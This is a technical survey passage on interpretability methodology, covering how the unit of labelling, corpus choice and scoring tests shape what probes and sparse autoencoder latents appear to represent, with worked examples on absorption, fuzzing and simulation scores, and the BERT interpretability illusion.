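*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) studies phrases that don't appear in the text. In one prompt, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". Existing "lens" methods rank the tokens in the vocabulary by how well they match an activation, so they can show "black" but not "black hole", and "black" could also come from "black coffee". Adding or averaging the vectors for the two words doesn't solve this,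 because "hole black" would get the same vector.

Gong and colleagues instead insert the candidate phrase into a fixed text, which consists of an instruction to remember the phrase followed by a sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France. They read the activations in the sentence about Paris, subtract the usual activation at each position, and use what remains as the vector for the phrase.

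To test this, they took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models, so that each word already had a reference vector. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", and checked whether the pieces could be matched to the original word among the 500.

| Vector used | Share of words identified, across five models |
|---|---|
| First piece | 29.0–58.2% |
| Mean of the two pieces | 23.4–66.8% |
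| Vector read after the whole word | 98.0–99.8% |

The mean was worse than the first piece in one of the five models. This doesn't show that every average over a phrase is bad. If the vectors come from running the model on the phrase in order, the one at "port" can already contain information about "air", so the average depends on the order. The experiment also doesn't test the most obvious alternative, the activation at the last piece.

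On 2,400 prompts like the one about black holes, the full method placed the right concept among the top ten entries 36.6 percent of the time with one lens and 54.5 percent with another. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates, the rate was between 80.2 and 98.8 percent, depending on the model and lens. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was missing from the list. Single tokens avoid this problem because a method can score the whole vocabulary.

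### A detector for invented names and dates

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag names, dates and citations that a model has made up. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and mark each name, date or citation in a model's answer as supported or not. They gave each token in an item that item's label, and labelled all other tokens as not hallucinated. Their main training set contained about 25,000 answers.

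Copying a phrase's label to its tokens causes a difficulty. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, but all the tokens get the label "hallucinated". Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ)

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over phrases. pᵢ is the predicted probability for token i, yᵢ and yₛ are the token and phrase labels, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The weight wᵢ is 10 inside a marked phrase and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from tokens to phrases.

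Suppose the incorrect phrase "born in 2002" has four tokens, and the probe gives "02" a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.1. Before weighting, the token penalties add up to about 7.0 (3 × 2.30 + 0.11), even though the probe has found the error. The phrase penalty is only 0.11 because it depends only on the highest token probability. When a phrase is correct, the phrase penalty pushes down the probability of every token.

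The informative token in a phrase can come before the last one. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) groups hallucinated tokens by their position in the marked phrase and finds that the first differs from those that follow. A single score per phrase would hide this difference.

Obeso and colleagues gave each phrase the highest score among its tokens. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small changes to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for the best method based on the model's uncertainty. When 10 percent of the supported items were wrongly flagged, the two probes detected 65 and 72 percent of the hallucinated ones.

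The labels limit what these scores can show. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84 percent of 50 items. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling procedure found 80.6 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the labels, and the probe may also have learned some of the labeller's habits.

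The length of the training texts mattered too. Probes trained on short answers, with one labelled phrase each, scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many training examples they had. On short answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC lower than those trained on short ones.

Scoring by phrase rather than by token also gives long errors less weight, because a 20-token span counts once instead of 20 times. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with marked hallucinations, the median marked span has 5 tokens, but 9.2 percent have more than 20.

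Even the rule for counting a phrase as correctly detected can affect a comparison between methods. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector that Rakuten uses in its AI agents to find names, addresses, phone numbers and emails. The detector classifies tokens, but Goodfire scores whole items. Goodfire's SAE probe matched the recall of a fine-tuned language model when the predicted boundaries had to be exact, but had lower recall when covering half of an item's tokens was enough.

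### Sentences and longer texts

Labels on sentences can make a single latent look sufficient to detect a linguistic phenomenon. In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) built pairs of sentences, one with a linguistic phenomenon and one without, such as "I like these books" and "I like this book". They then looked for latents in Llama-3.1-8B that were active on the first but not the second. One latent for the past tense separated the sentences perfectly, and one for plural nouns scored 99.4 out of 100, but metaphor scored only 81.6.

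Bondielli and colleagues needed 34 latents for nouns in a closely related model, but the two results are compatible, because Jing and colleagues tested whether a latent was active on a sentence, not whether it was active on every plural noun in it. They also used a narrower concept, purpose-built sentences and a different SAE, so the label unit alone can't explain the difference.

The past-tense latent had a perfect score but not much influence on the outputs. Setting it to a high value made the past tense more prominent in 6 of 50 outputs (12 percent), compared with 2 of 50 (4 percent) when the researchers changed random latents instead.

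For longer texts, *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) reports probes that predict the genre of a chunk of text. The best reached an F1 of 0.98 on synthetic texts but 0.71 on CORE, a collection with more genres. The probes beat a control task on both. The lower score on CORE may come from the larger number of genres, less uniform writing, or both. A single label per chunk also doesn't show which parts of the chunk the probe relied on.

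### The same texts with three kinds of label

These studies all differ in more than the label unit. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, come much closer to isolating it. They wanted to remove medical knowledge from a model's training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and needed a probe to find the medical tokens. They trained three probes on the same collection of 128,000 academic and web documents.

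For the first probe, they labelled individual tokens using an SAE. They selected 600 latents with medical descriptions, and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these latents were unusually active on it (four standard deviations above their mean). They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one of the latents was active, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing. They did this to capture all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". For the other two probes, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or whole documents, and each token got the label of its sentence or document.

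All three probes read single tokens, and Rathi and Radford scored all three against the SAE-based token labels. The probes trained on sentence and document labels were only slightly worse than the one trained on token labels. The researchers also used each probe to filter training data for new language models of up to 521 million parameters. The coarser labels again gave slightly worse results, and the gap grew with model size.

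This is surprising, because many of the labels that tokens inherited from their documents must have been wrong. In documents that a separate document classifier flagged as medical, the SAE method marked only half of the tokens as medical.

A simplified example shows how a probe can learn to identify medical words even when some of its training labels are wrong. Suppose 1,000 tokens each inherit their document's label. The medical documents contain 250 medical words and 250 ordinary ones, and the other documents contain 500 ordinary words. A quarter of the labels are then wrong, because 250 ordinary words are labelled medical. If the probe cannot distinguish ordinary words in medical documents from those in other documents, it gives all 750 a one-third probability of being medical, since a third of them have that label. It gives medical words a probability of 1, so a threshold of one half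 classifies every token correctly.

This no longer works if the activations at ordinary words also reveal the document's topic. The probe could then fit the inherited labels perfectly by classifying all 500 tokens as medical, and half of those classifications would be wrong. The small loss that Rathi and Radford found suggests that their probes mostly avoided this problem.

Two features of the design limit how far this result generalizes. The token labels used for scoring came from the same SAE procedure used to train the first probe, so that probe could score higher by learning the procedure's quirks. With human labels, the coarser probes might score better or worse. The activations came from two small models, one processing text from left to right and the other from right to left, so each token had context from both sides, unlike in an ordinary language model.

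Rathi and Radford also trained a probe to classify whole documents, and it reached an F1 of 0.94 on test data, against 0.89 for their best token probe. The higher score doesn't mean that documents are the better unit, because the two probes did different tasks and were scored against different labels. A document score also doesn't locate the medical content. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) excludes sentence and document probes from its comparison of hallucination detectors for this reason, as they produce one score per claim. Rathi and Radford's coarse-label probes avoid the problem because they were trained on labels for whole sentences or documents but still made predictions for single tokens.

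## How can a narrower or broader feature be told apart from the labelled concept?

Suppose an SAE latent is active on every French noun and on nothing else. A test set contains 1,000 French tokens, of which 250 are nouns, and many English tokens. If each token has its own label, the latent's precision for "French" is 100 percent, because it is never active on English, but its recall is only 25 percent.

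Suppose the labels apply to whole documents, and a document is classified as French if the latent's maximum over its tokens is above zero. If nouns make up a quarter of French tokens and occur independently, the probability that a ten-token sentence contains at least one noun is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. For a 100-token document, it is practically 100 percent. The latent then has nearly perfect precision and recall.

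The document labels therefore support the name "French", while the token labels and a look at the 250 active tokens point to "French noun".

### Precision and recall as signs of breadth

Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall as clues to a feature's breadth. High precision with low recall suggests that the feature is more specific than the labelled concept, as with the French nouns. High recall with low precision suggests that it is either more general or responds to several unrelated things, but precision and recall alone aren't enough to tell which. For example, the neurons for compounds such as "social security" all had higher recall than precision because they also responded to unrelated phrases.

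The clues also don't show what the feature represents. The passive-verb neuron had high recall and low precision, while the neuron for most other verbs had high precision and low recall for "verb". Only the activations on single tokens showed which words each neuron activated on and which it didn't.

Precision and recall both depend on the activation threshold. Suppose a latent activates at 5 on French nouns and at 1 on all other French words. With a threshold of 2, it has the same precision and recall as the noun latent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises its recall to 100 percent, while the noun latent's recall stays at 25 percent.

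Recall depends only on the examples that have the concept, while precision also depends on those that lack it. A feature that is active only on French and Spanish has 100 percent precision for "French" on a test set of 1,000 French and 1,000 English tokens. Replacing 500 of the English tokens with Spanish ones lowers its precision to 67 percent (1,000 out of 1,500). A feature that is too broad can therefore go unnoticed unless the examples without the concept include whatever else it responds to.

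### Which negatives can reveal the difference

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who is looking for a feature that represents politicians. The table shows where three candidate features would be active:

| Example | "Politician" | "Political" | "Person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A politician's name | yes | yes | yes |
| Another person's name | no | no | yes |
| "The Democratic Party" | no | yes | no |
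| An unrelated random token | no | no | no |

If the dataset contains only people's names, the "politician" and "political" features give the same results. If it contains politicians' names and random tokens, the "person" feature does as well as the "politician" feature, because few random tokens concern people who aren't politicians. To separate all three features, the researcher needs to include both the names of people who aren't politicians and political words that aren't people's names.

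Rare negatives need special care even when the dataset contains some. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles. Suppose a collection of a million tokens has 1,000 in paper titles and 1,500 in section titles, and a neuron is active on all 2,500. Its precision for paper titles is 40 percent. But a test with the 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random others would include only one or two tokens from section titles, so the precision would appear to be above 99 percent. (These counts are invented.)

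The unit of labelling limits which negative examples a researcher can use. With token labels, the verbs and adjectives next to a French noun can serve as negatives for "French noun". Document labels would require French documents without nouns, which hardly exist, so labelling ordinary documents by whether they contain the concept cannot separate "French" from "French noun". Document labels can still expose a feature that responds to Romance languages in general, because Spanish documents are easy to find.

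With sentence labels, the negative examples can contain the same word as the positive ones. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) defines 1,344 concepts by comparing sentences that use a keyword in one sense with sentences that lack the keyword. For another 297 concepts, the negatives contain the same keyword in a different sense. A feature that responds to the word "note" in any sense would pass the first kind of test for "note" meaning a reminder, but it would fail the second because the negatives include sentences about musical notes.

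For longer passages, *PoolBench* (2026) constructs negative examples in two ways. When local markers carry a concept, it uses the same passage with the markers removed or replaced. When the concept is spread through the content, it samples separate texts, such as positive and negative film reviews. Editing the markers keeps the topic fixed, so a feature that responds only to the topic can't distinguish the two versions, but one that responds to the markers rather than the concept still can. Separately sampled reviews may differ in more than sentiment.

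Some features are narrower than the label in one way and broader in another. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches SAE latents to labelled concepts in images. The four images that most activated the latent for "sports ball" all showed tennis. If the latent responds to tennis scenes, it would miss footballs but activate on a tennis court without a ball, so a test needs both kinds of image. Another latent was matched to birds with orange upperparts, but the orange in its top images was on the underparts, so the right negatives would be birds that are orange only underneath. Four images are too few to establish what either latent represents, but they can help in choosing what to test next.

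### Splitting and absorption

An SAE latent can have low recall even when its concept has been identified correctly, because SAE training may divide one concept among several latents. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using the first letter of a token, a concept whose labels are beyond dispute. They trained a linear probe for each letter on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for the same model.

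In one study, an SAE showed feature splitting, with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Each latent misses the other's tokens, so it has low recall for "starts with L", but the two together cover the concept. To detect splits, the study added latents to a probe one at a time and counted a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03.

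The SAE might also have split "French" into several latents, one for nouns and others for verbs, adjectives and so on. "French noun" would still be the right name for the noun latent, but its low recall for "French" would not show that the model lacks a general representation of French.

Feature absorption leaves gaps that are harder to predict. In another SAE, a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S" had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. It aligned with the "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as much as the main latent did, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed this latent, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Removing only the part of the latent that did not lie along the probe's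 direction had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such gaps. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a token has both. If each direction has its own latent, both latents activate at 1 and the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. A single latent that points midway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. The SAE therefore has a lower loss if the "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

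A toy experiment produced the same result. One feature was present in 25 percent of the inputs and another in 5 percent. When the two occurred independently, the SAE learned a separate latent for each. When the rarer feature occurred only together with the more common one, the latent for the common feature did not activate on inputs that contained both. Its precision was still perfect, but its recall was 80 percent because it missed 5 of every 25 inputs that had the common feature.

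The breadth of a latent depends partly on how researchers trained the SAE, which limits what precision and recall can show about the model. In Gemma Scope, SAEs that allow few active latents per token tended to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, and SAEs that allow many tended to show the reverse. A probe on the ordinary activations is a useful check. If the probe finds the concept in tokens that the latent misses, the information is present in those activations.

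Chanin and colleagues use the probe in this way to measure absorption, looking for tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the latents for that letter are inactive. They count a case as absorption if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and points partly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is weakened but still active.

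### Gaps that readers can't explain

Without labels for the concept, researchers can still test whether a latent responds to texts like those that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 text fragments that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it. This is close to recall, but with the concept defined by the example fragments rather than by a label.

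Of 2,061 latents tested from an SAE with about a million, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Of those 1,347, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or lower. A latent with clear activating examples may therefore fail to respond to similar text.

In most cases where a new text failed to activate a latent, the latent probably wasn't detecting a narrower concept that the text lacked. People compared 62 of these texts with the latent's real examples and rated 79 percent indistinguishable from them, versus 83 percent of texts that did activate the latent. A latent could still respond to a distinction that readers don't notice in a short fragment. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, as expected if absorption contributes to the gaps.

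### Finding broad and narrow latents without labels

If an SAE has both a broad latent and several narrow ones, their activations might show how they are related. A "tennis racket" latent, for example, should be active only when a "tennis" latent is. A common test for such parent-child pairs is

coverage = (tokens on which both are active) / (tokens on which the child is active)

and a pair passes if the coverage exceeds a chosen threshold. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that this test accepts unrelated pairs. One latent in a language model's SAE mainly responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". The test matched it with a supposed child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was also weakly active on those words. Another latent was active on 20 percent of all tokens and had no clear meaning, but it passed as the parent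 of most of the narrow latents.

A second condition therefore requires the directions of both parent and child to resemble the direction of a probe for the child's concept. The political latent failed this condition when tested as a child of the time latent. Coverage can also reject real parent-child pairs. For example, "starts with S" is broader than "short", but after absorption its latent is inactive on exactly the tokens where the "short" latent is active.

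In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of SAE trained on image data. For most types, they used 500,000 images to build a hierarchy based on how often one feature was active when another was. They then used another 500,000 images to check whether child features were more specific than their parents, whether children of the same parent were similar, and whether parents and children activated together in a consistent way.

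A standard SAE for CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, already grouped many features sensibly. About a third of its features fitted into the hierarchy, and child features were mostly more specific than their parents. But parents were often active when none of their children were, and the activation strengths of parents and children were weakly related. Most of the hierarchies had little beyond two levels. The exception was an SAE trained with several nested limits on how many features can be active, where 1,147 of 3,341 features were at a depth of three or more. One SAE had a hierarchy built into its design, but its child features were generally no more specific than their parents.

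Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the parent feature stays active but weakens as the child feature strengthens. This can lower recall too if the threshold for counting a feature as active is above zero. A "tennis" feature could then miss the images that show a racket most clearly.

Similar trends appeared in two models that give one vector per image and a third that gives one per image patch. The problems therefore don't seem to be limited to one unit, though the models also differed in other ways. It can also be hard to guess the right negatives. One parent grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables, apparently because captions use the word "pool" for all of them. A test that compared swimming pools with random photographs would probably miss the billiards tables.

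### Concepts that occur together

A feature may also represent a different concept that usually occurs with the labelled one, rather than a narrower or broader version of it. Suppose half the sentences in a dataset are about science, half are positive in tone, and the two labels have a correlation of 0.9. The labels then agree on 95 percent of the sentences, so a perfect detector of positive tone has 95 percent precision and recall for "science". On sentences where tone and topic are independent, precision and recall both fall to 50 percent.

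Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, set up this kind of test with sentences generated from a grammar. Each sentence had four labels: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). All four labels applied to the whole sentence, so differences between the concepts couldn't come from the label unit. They generated 382,459 training sentences and varied the correlation between pairs of concept values, such as science and positive sentiment, from 0 to 1. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlations.

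One study trained probes and several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each concept value, it picked the feature that correlated most with the label in the training data, then measured that feature's correlation with the label on the test sentences. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average of these test correlations. A feature that was picked for "science" but represents positive sentiment would score poorly.

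Moderate correlations in the training data did not seriously hurt the probes, whose scores held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. The probes still did best until the correlation reached 0.9. One type of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, held steady even at a correlation of 1. But it was trained on the last layer and the other SAEs on a middle layer, so the choice of layer may explain some of the difference between them.

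To find out why the SAEs scored lower than the probes, Mueller and colleagues measured how each feature's importance was divided among the concepts. If pⱼ is the share of a feature's importance that goes to concept j, its disentanglement is

D = 1 + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

with the number of concepts as the base of the logarithm. With four concepts, a feature that helps to predict only tense has a D of 1. One that is equally useful for tense and voice has a D of 0.5, and one that is equally useful for all four has a D of 0. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to how one concept's importance is divided among the features. It is 1 if a single feature does all the work.

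The SAEs had high disentanglement (most features were informative about one concept) but low completeness (each concept was spread over many features). When probes were limited to a set number of features, their performance generally levelled off at about ten, though with one type of SAE it was still improving at 50. Single features therefore scored low mainly because concepts were split across features, not because features mixed several concepts.

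The results changed when the researchers intervened by setting the best feature for each concept to five times its highest training value. They used probes on the last layer to measure how the evidence for every concept changed, then divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. The average of this selectivity score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE and the training correlation.

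An intervention can have a low selectivity score even when it changes its target more than any other value. If it changes the target by 2 and seven other values by 1 each, the score is 2/7, or 0.29. The interventions generally strengthened the intended concept, but they often affected unrelated ones too. Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features can't explain the effects on unrelated concepts.

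The strength of the intervention may explain some of the side effects, since five times the highest training value is far outside a feature's normal range. The grammar is also much less varied than ordinary text. Even so, the experiment shows that a feature can respond selectively and still affect several concepts when researchers change it.

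## How do feature descriptions depend on the texts they are written and tested on?

Feature descriptions don't require a labelled dataset, but language models write and test them on particular passages. A description such as "legal text" can therefore depend on where the passages come from, how long they are and whether the active tokens are marked.

### Writing a description

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each SAE latent was active. For each latent, they chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed the strength of each activation. Llama 3.1 70B read the passages and wrote a short description of the pattern. One example in its prompt marks phrases such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home",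 and describes them as common idioms that convey positive sentiment. To test a description, a language model acting as scorer used it to judge 100 passages that activated the latent and 100 that didn't.

A feature's description depends on which active passages are shown to the model that writes it. One latent was most active on the idea of a buffer, something that separates or protects, and the model described that idea when it was shown only the latent's strongest passages. When it was shown passages from the whole range of activations, it wrote a broader description that also covered "buff" and "Buffy". The scorer judged 93 percent of the test passages correctly with the broader description and 74 percent with the narrower one.

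For another latent, the strongest passages worked better. The description based on them, about food and events with food, gave 89 percent accuracy. The description based on the wider sample was a vague remark about tokens near prepositions and articles, and it gave 54 percent accuracy, little better than guessing.

Descriptions based only on the passages that activated the latent most strongly did worse on average, mainly because they missed passages that activated it weakly. A test that used only strongly activating passages would not have shown this.

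The corpus also determines which latents the model can describe. About 15 percent of the latents in an SAE with 131,000 were never active in the ten million tokens of web text. When Paulo and colleagues used the Pile, a mixed collection closer to the SAE's training data, the share of inactive latents fell to 1 percent. They also expected 32 tokens to be too few for latents that depend on a longer stretch of text.

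### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation, the oldest of the common tests, in 2023. The scorer uses the description to predict the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons that Bills and colleagues described scored at least 0.8.

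Paulo and colleagues added two tests that take less compute than simulation. In detection, the scorer sees an unmarked passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the description. Simulation and fuzzing therefore test a description on tokens, while detection tests it on passages.

Suppose a latent activates only on the word "hereby", but a model has described it as "legal text". The test has ten contract extracts that each contain "hereby" once, and ten texts for which the correct answer is no. Every text is ten tokens long. The scorer applies the description literally, so it accepts any marked word in a contract as legal text.

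| Test | Texts on which the right answer is no | Accuracy of "legal text" | Accuracy of "the word 'hereby'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | cookbook passages | 100% | 100% |
| Detection | contracts without "hereby" | 50% | 100% |
| Fuzzing | the same extracts with another word marked | 50% | 100% |
| Fuzzing | cookbook passages with a random word marked | 100% | 100% |

The description "legal text" passes detection when the contrasting passages come from cookbooks, because the scorer only needs to recognise a contract. It also passes fuzzing when the wrong marks are in cookbooks, because the scorer can reject them by topic. It fails fuzzing when the wrong marks are in contracts, because the description gives no reason to choose "hereby" over "parties" or "agree". Fuzzing therefore tests whether a description picks out the right token only if some of the wrong marks are in the same kind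 of text as the right ones.

When a simulator uses the description "legal text" to predict activations on the contracts and the cookbook passages, it predicts the same value for all ten tokens of a contract. If the latent's activation is 1 on "hereby" and 0 elsewhere, the predictions correlate with the actual activations at only 0.23.

### Where the tests disagree

Paulo and colleagues compared the tests on 800 descriptions. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores. Detection and simulation scores had a rank correlation of only 0.44, which makes sense because a scorer can recognise the right passages without knowing which tokens are active. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages. These ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

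Individual latents show why these disagreements occur. One latent, described as representing web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer mostly had to distinguish marked links from other marked text, as in the last row of the table above. In simulation, it had to work out where in each link the latent was active.

Another latent had the reverse of the "hereby" problem. Its description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 in fuzzing but 0.43 in detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs when they were marked, but such verbs occur in so many passages that it couldn't predict which passages would activate the latent.

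Detection is nevertheless a common choice for comparing SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues use it for the interpretability score in SAEBench, with random passages as the negatives. A latent for "hereby" could score very well there with the description "legal text".

The describing model and the scorer can also work with different units of text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier for AI-written text built from latents with readable descriptions. The describing model reads short snippets centred on the most active token, with active tokens marked. The scorer then sorts 50 documents into groups by its estimate of how strongly each one activates the latent. The researchers call the resulting rank correlation a simulation score, although it is calculated over documents, not tokens. That suits their classifier,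 which uses each latent's maximum activation over a document, but a high score doesn't show that the description identifies the right tokens.

A low score is also hard to interpret. *DECODE* (2026) points out that the latent may have no coherent pattern, or the describing model may have missed the pattern. Absorption, in which a narrower latent activates instead of a broader one in some cases, can also lower the score of a sensible description.

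A description can be accurate and still fit many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined descriptions that a human expert had written for 722 latents in two models. The expert had described 101 of them as "plural nouns", though notes on some of these mentioned restrictions such as algebra or scientific contexts. Some repetition is harmless, since a model can represent the same concept in several layers. But a detection score involves only one latent at a time, so it can't show whether the description distinguishes that latent from the other 100. McCann proposes a method, not yet tested, that would score the description on passages that activate one latent but not a similar one, and vice versa. A description that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5.

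### Scoring well without reading the description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked whether simple rules could pass fuzzing tests while ignoring the description. Chen took the results of 1,001 tests from Neuronpedia, a public website about model features. The tests covered 500 latents in GPT-2 small. Chen reconstructed the marks in the passages and found that passages that activated the latent had 1.9 marks on average, while the others had 3.6.

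With the two kinds of passage weighted equally, a rule that only counted marks reached 97 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to supply this rule with the number of marks in the inactive passages, but a version that used only the visible marks still reached 90 percent on 500 other latents, compared with 84 percent for the language models.

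The language models may not have used this cue. When Chen gave both kinds of passage the same pattern of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but the accuracy of the one original scorer available for the test hardly changed. So the flaw in the test doesn't prove that the stored scores are too high, but 84 percent isn't evidence of a good description until someone has ruled out the easier ways to get it.

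Simulation scores have a different problem, which comes directly from the unit. Although the scorer makes a prediction for every token, it can earn a positive score just by telling passages apart. Chen uses a formula that separates the two sources of success:

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

Here r is the simulation score. η² is the share of variance in the real activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted passage averages, weighted by passage length, and r_w is the correlation between the real and predicted deviations of tokens from their passage averages. The first term measures how well the predictions track the real activations within passages, and the second measures how well they track differences between passages.

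In the "hereby" example, the predictions for "legal text" are constant within each passage, so η̂ is 1. The first term is therefore zero, and the whole score of 0.23 comes from the second term. r_b is 1 because the predicted averages separate contracts from cookbooks perfectly.

The same thing could happen in real data. Chen sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, whose test passages mix strongly activating and random ones. Predicting the neuron's true average activation in a passage at every token would give a mean score of 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions for individual tokens scored only 0.160. A score that high could therefore come entirely from recognising passages, even though simulation is supposed to test predictions for individual tokens.

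Some descriptions help locate the active tokens. Chen tested a commercial model called Jev on passages cut at random positions, so that the strongest activation wasn't always in the middle. Jev's mean score was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled among latents. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from within passages.

A good score also doesn't show that the feature reflects something the model learned. Chen and McCann both cite Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on models with random weights scored about as well as SAEs trained on real models. One likely reason is that a random model's activations still depend on which token is present, so a latent can respond to a particular word and have an accurate description.

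### The BERT illusion

Before language models began writing feature descriptions, researchers had found that interpretations depend on the corpus. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. For each sentence, they read the activation at a single position, the CLS token in the last layer, which gave a vector of 768 numbers.

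They then looked at the ten sentences that produced the highest value for each chosen neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one of the Wikipedia sets described historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described characters taking objects out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have had a clear and convincing interpretation, but it would have depended on which corpus they used.

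To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. They covered 25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets of sentences. Two annotators looked at each set:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 80% | 8% |
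| Highest on a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were therefore mostly real properties of the sentences, but they changed with the corpus. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four sources. Random directions produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern for a direction is no evidence that the model uses that direction to represent anything.

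Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the sentence vectors are arranged. Sentences from different sources lie in different regions, and a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's source. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common. In another corpus, a different group of similar sentences will be farthest along that direction.

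"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes three ways BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, moving in a certain direction makes mathematical sentences more common from any starting point. If it is dataset-level, such a direction works only in the region where one corpus lies. If it is local, mathematical sentences form a cluster, but no direction makes them increasingly common.

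A list of top sentences can't distinguish these cases, so the researchers also examined the rest of the activation range. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 percent of the neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. In each of the four corpora, 1.9 percent of the pairs did. Almost none would do so by chance, so BERT does seem to have some global directions, but far fewer than a single corpus would suggest.

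### Do newer methods avoid the illusion?

Methods have changed since 2021. Researchers now usually record activations at every token instead of one number per sentence, so they can see whether a feature responded to the date or to something later in the sentence. Many also sample passages from the whole range of activations and test the description on text that wasn't used to write it.

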